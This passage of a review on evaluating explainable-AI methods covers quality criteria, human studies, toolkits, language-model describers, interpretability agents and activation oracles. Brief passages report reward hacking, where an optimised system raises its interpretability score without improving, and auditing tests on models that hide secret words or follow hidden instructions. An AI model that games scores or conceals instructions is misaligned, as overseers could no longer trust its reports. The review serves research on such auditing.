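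Faithfulness is one of twelve properties that Nauta and colleagues think researchers should evaluate:

| Group | Properties |
|---|---|
| Content | **Correctness** (faithful to the model), **completeness** (covers all of its behaviour), **consistency** (identical inputs get identical explanations), **continuity** (similar inputs get similar ones), **contrastivity** (shows why this outcome occurred and not another), **covariate complexity** (uses concepts people understand) |
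| Presentation | **Compactness** (short), **composition** (clear format), **confidence** (includes a measure of certainty) |
| User | **Context** (fits the user's needs), **coherence** (agrees with what people already believe), **controllability** (lets the user correct or adjust it) |

Few papers cover much of this list. Among those that introduced a method and measured its quality, 73 measured only one property, often coherence. In the whole review, only two papers tested whether an explanation's stated confidence was accurate.

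Nauta and colleagues warn that it may be unreasonable to expect a method to score well on all twelve properties, because some of them conflict. Coherence can conflict with correctness, since a correct explanation of the husky classifier highlights the snow when readers expect it to highlight the animal. Completeness can conflict with compactness, since the full case table for the model with ten switches is complete but too long to be compact.

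One proposal for handling these conflicts is to get the content right first and simplify it for the reader afterwards. This order lets a developer compare the two versions and measure what the simplification lost.

The twelve properties don't include running time or the range of models and data a method can handle. A method could do well on all twelve and still work only on image networks.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

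In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had a title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 (0.7% of the total) actually included one.

The true share is probably higher, because the search counted a paper as a possible human study only if its title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". It would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", a common name for this kind of research. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would still be only 7%.

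Nauta and colleagues read the papers themselves for their conference review and found a much higher figure. Of the 312 papers that introduced a method, 22% included a user study. But fewer than a quarter of those studies, or about 16 papers, involved experts in the field where people would use the explanations.

Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and others had only two or three experts. Some asked participants little more than whether they found the explanation explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously bad alternative. A good result on either test does not show that the explanation helped anyone predict, correct or use a model.

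Language models could replace some human readers, which would make testing much cheaper. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses them to score how interpretable a model is, but acknowledges it is unclear how well these scores reflect human understanding. It also reports reward hacking, in which the system being optimised raises its score without becoming more interpretable.

### A toolkit or a single framework

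Pluralists would stop looking for a universal method and instead give users a set of methods and a rule for choosing one based on the question. An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan approved needs a counterfactual. Someone who asks how a prediction differs from the average needs SHAP values, and someone who asks what a small change would do needs a gradient or a direct query to the model.

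The best argument for using several methods is that these questions have different correct answers. In the example of 2x₁ + x₂, a small change in the first feature affects the output more than the same change in the second, but the second feature contributes more to the output. No method that gives each feature a single score can express both facts.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PnPXAI*, compare their own software library with five others:

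| Library | Data types | Methods | Help for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | Tables, images, text, time series | Model-agnostic and model-specific | Scores explanations |
| OmniXAI | Tables, images, text, time series | Model-agnostic and model-specific | None listed |
| AutoXAI | Tables | Model-agnostic | Recommends, scores and tunes methods |
| Xaitk-Saliency | Images | Model-agnostic | None listed |
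| OpenXAI | Tables | Model-agnostic and some model-specific | Scores explanations |
| PnPXAI | Tables, images, text, time series | Model-agnostic and model-specific | Detects the model type; recommends, scores and tunes methods |

The comparison has no columns for graphs, audio or video, and its columns for user support match the features of the developers' own library.

PnPXAI chooses methods based on the model and the data, regardless of what the user wants to know. The software identifies the parts of a network, such as convolutional or attention layers, and looks up which methods can run on them. In one example, it recommends nine methods for a network that answers questions about pictures. It can then tune each method and score the results for correctness, continuity and compactness.

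Even listing which methods can run on which models and data types involves judgement. PnPXAI's list for tabular data contains only LIME and KernelSHAP, yet Kim and colleagues also apply Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation to a network that predicts kidney injury from 79 hospital measurements. The 31 machine-learning researchers and developers they surveyed were satisfied with the software, but the survey did not test whether it helped them understand a model.

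A toolkit also makes it easy to pick a convenient explanation. A lender with nine explanations of a refusal can send the applicant the one that looks most reasonable. Krishna and colleagues found that data scientists tend to settle disagreements between methods by rules of thumb, so anyone who uses several methods has to decide how to choose between them before seeing the results.

Supporters of unification want a single framework in which users can set the question an explanation should answer. Han and colleagues showed that this is possible for eight popular methods, which differ only in how they alter the input and what the explanation has to match. The best argument for unification is that it makes these choices explicit. An auditor could learn one procedure instead of several, and could see when two explanations disagree because they cover different neighbourhoods around the input. Researchers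 could also run the same tests on every version of the procedure.

The framework does not include sparse autoencoders, relevance propagation or most global methods. A shared software interface can cover more methods, but it standardizes only the commands. An analyst can run two methods with the same line of code and still be answering a different question with each.

### Describing an image classifier in words

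Some researchers hope that language models can serve as general explainers, since a sentence can describe any kind of model to anyone who can read. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, use them to describe what an image classifier has learned about each class. The method sees only the probabilities the classifier returns:

1. Start with a general description, such as "a picture of a random object".
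2. Have an image generator draw it.
3. Record the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen class.
4. Have one language model suggest changes, based on whether the probability rose or fell and how low it still is, and have another rewrite the description.
5. Repeat up to 1,000 times, and keep the five words that give the highest probability when the generator draws each one alone.

One test compared these words with the true names of 30 classes, and random words scored 0.03. The test used the same classes for a convolutional network and a vision transformer, so it also shows how well each method works when the architecture changes.

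| Method | What it needs | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | Internals and images | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| WWW | Internals and images | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| DEXTER | Internals | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| UNBOX | Output probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 |

CLIPDissect went from first to last, while UNBOX, which had the least access, went from second to first. But matching the class name measures coherence more than faithfulness. The transformer's "space bar" class, for example, responds to scenes of typing whether or not the key is visible, so a faithful description would mention typing and score lower as a result. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect a bias in the classifier instead of a fault in the method, so the score can't be used to distinguish the two.

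A test on a known shortcut provides better evidence. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so classifiers learn to use the background. UNBOX produced "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. The team used such words to find training pictures that didn't fit the shortcut, then retrained the classifier with more emphasis on them. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of pictures rose from 62.6% to 88.6%, close to the 89.9% that the same kind of retraining achieves with the correct group labels. Finding the words didn't require the original training pictures, but the retraining did.

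UNBOX can fail when a classifier relies on cues that are hard to put into words. For the howler monkey class, the important cues seem to be subtle textures and shapes among dense leaves, and changing the description hardly affected the probability. The method is also slow, since each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors and one class can take over four hours. The paper lists human validation among its contributions but doesn't report a study with people.

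### Agents that run experiments

A language model can also form hypotheses about another model and test them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to do this, using Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it parts of small language models that earlier studies had linked to particular tasks, such as working out who receives a gift in a sentence. For each part, the agent designed experiments, examined the results and described what the part does. Another language model, GPT-5, then judged whether the description matched the one human experts had published.

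The agent's descriptions often matched the experts', but overall they matched no more often than those of a simpler system that received one fixed batch of results and wrote its answer immediately. Haklay and colleagues also found that a match was poor evidence of success. Claude could list the parts of the gift circuit and their published roles without running any experiments, so it had memorised at least one of the answers. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorised answers.

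Memory did not explain everything, because the descriptions became much worse when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with noise. Some of the experts' answers were also doubtful. One study had labeled a component as attending to the previous word, but in 150 new texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They scored each grouping of components from −1 to 1 by how well it fitted this expectation. Random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The test doesn't check the agent's descriptions of the groups, which could all be wrong even if the grouping is correct.

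### Models that describe activations

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) took a copy of the model they wanted to explain and fine-tuned it on about a million examples. They inserted the original's activity into the copy's processing and asked the copy questions in ordinary English, such as whether a text was positive.

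Researchers tested the oracles on models with known secrets. In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, the model followed hidden instructions, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. But on one of three such tasks, the best method that didn't use internals did better than the oracle. It had the model complete a message that began "The secret is".

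An oracle that finds one in five secret words is useful only if the user can tell which answers to trust, and by default it gives no measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of measuring its confidence. Having the oracle score each answer from a list of candidates gave the highest accuracy and best separated right answers from wrong ones, but an auditor who has no idea what the model might be hiding can't supply that list.

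A describer may also answer correctly without drawing on the inspected model's internals. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), earlier work showed that a system could pass existing tests by reading the conversation alone, and that describers often report their own knowledge instead of the inspected model's. Tests built on secrets that never appear in the text, like those of Karvonen and colleagues, avoid the first problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that describers may need training on the same data distribution as the model they inspect, which an outside auditor may be unable to provide.

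An oracle can also miss a concept that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a model's activity contains from what an oracle can put into words, and studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. So if an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent, and the same is true if a sparse autoencoder has no feature for it.

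### Whether a common output is a common method

UNBOX, the research agent and the activation oracles all produce results in English, but they are separate methods that cover different parts of the range of models and data. UNBOX depends on an image generator, so a version for heart monitors would need software that turns descriptions into realistic heart signals. The agent's experiments use parts of a transformer that a tree ensemble lacks. An activation oracle is a modified copy of the language model it explains, and training one took 10 hours of processor time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours on a newer processor for one with 70 billion.

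Written explanations remove one obstacle to a universal method, because they can describe a delay between two events or a rule for selecting an input, which a single score per feature cannot.

An agent that used only a model's inputs and outputs could in principle study any model, choosing units and experiments to suit the data and the question. The pluralists' and unifiers' positions would then be similar, since the agent would be a single interface to many methods, with its own rule for choosing among them. It would still have to report its choices, because readers can't infer them from a fluent explanation.

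Researchers can check such a sentence by asking someone who has not seen the model to predict its outputs from the sentence. For the switch model, this test would expose the errors of the rule "ten times A", which is as easy to read as the correct rule.
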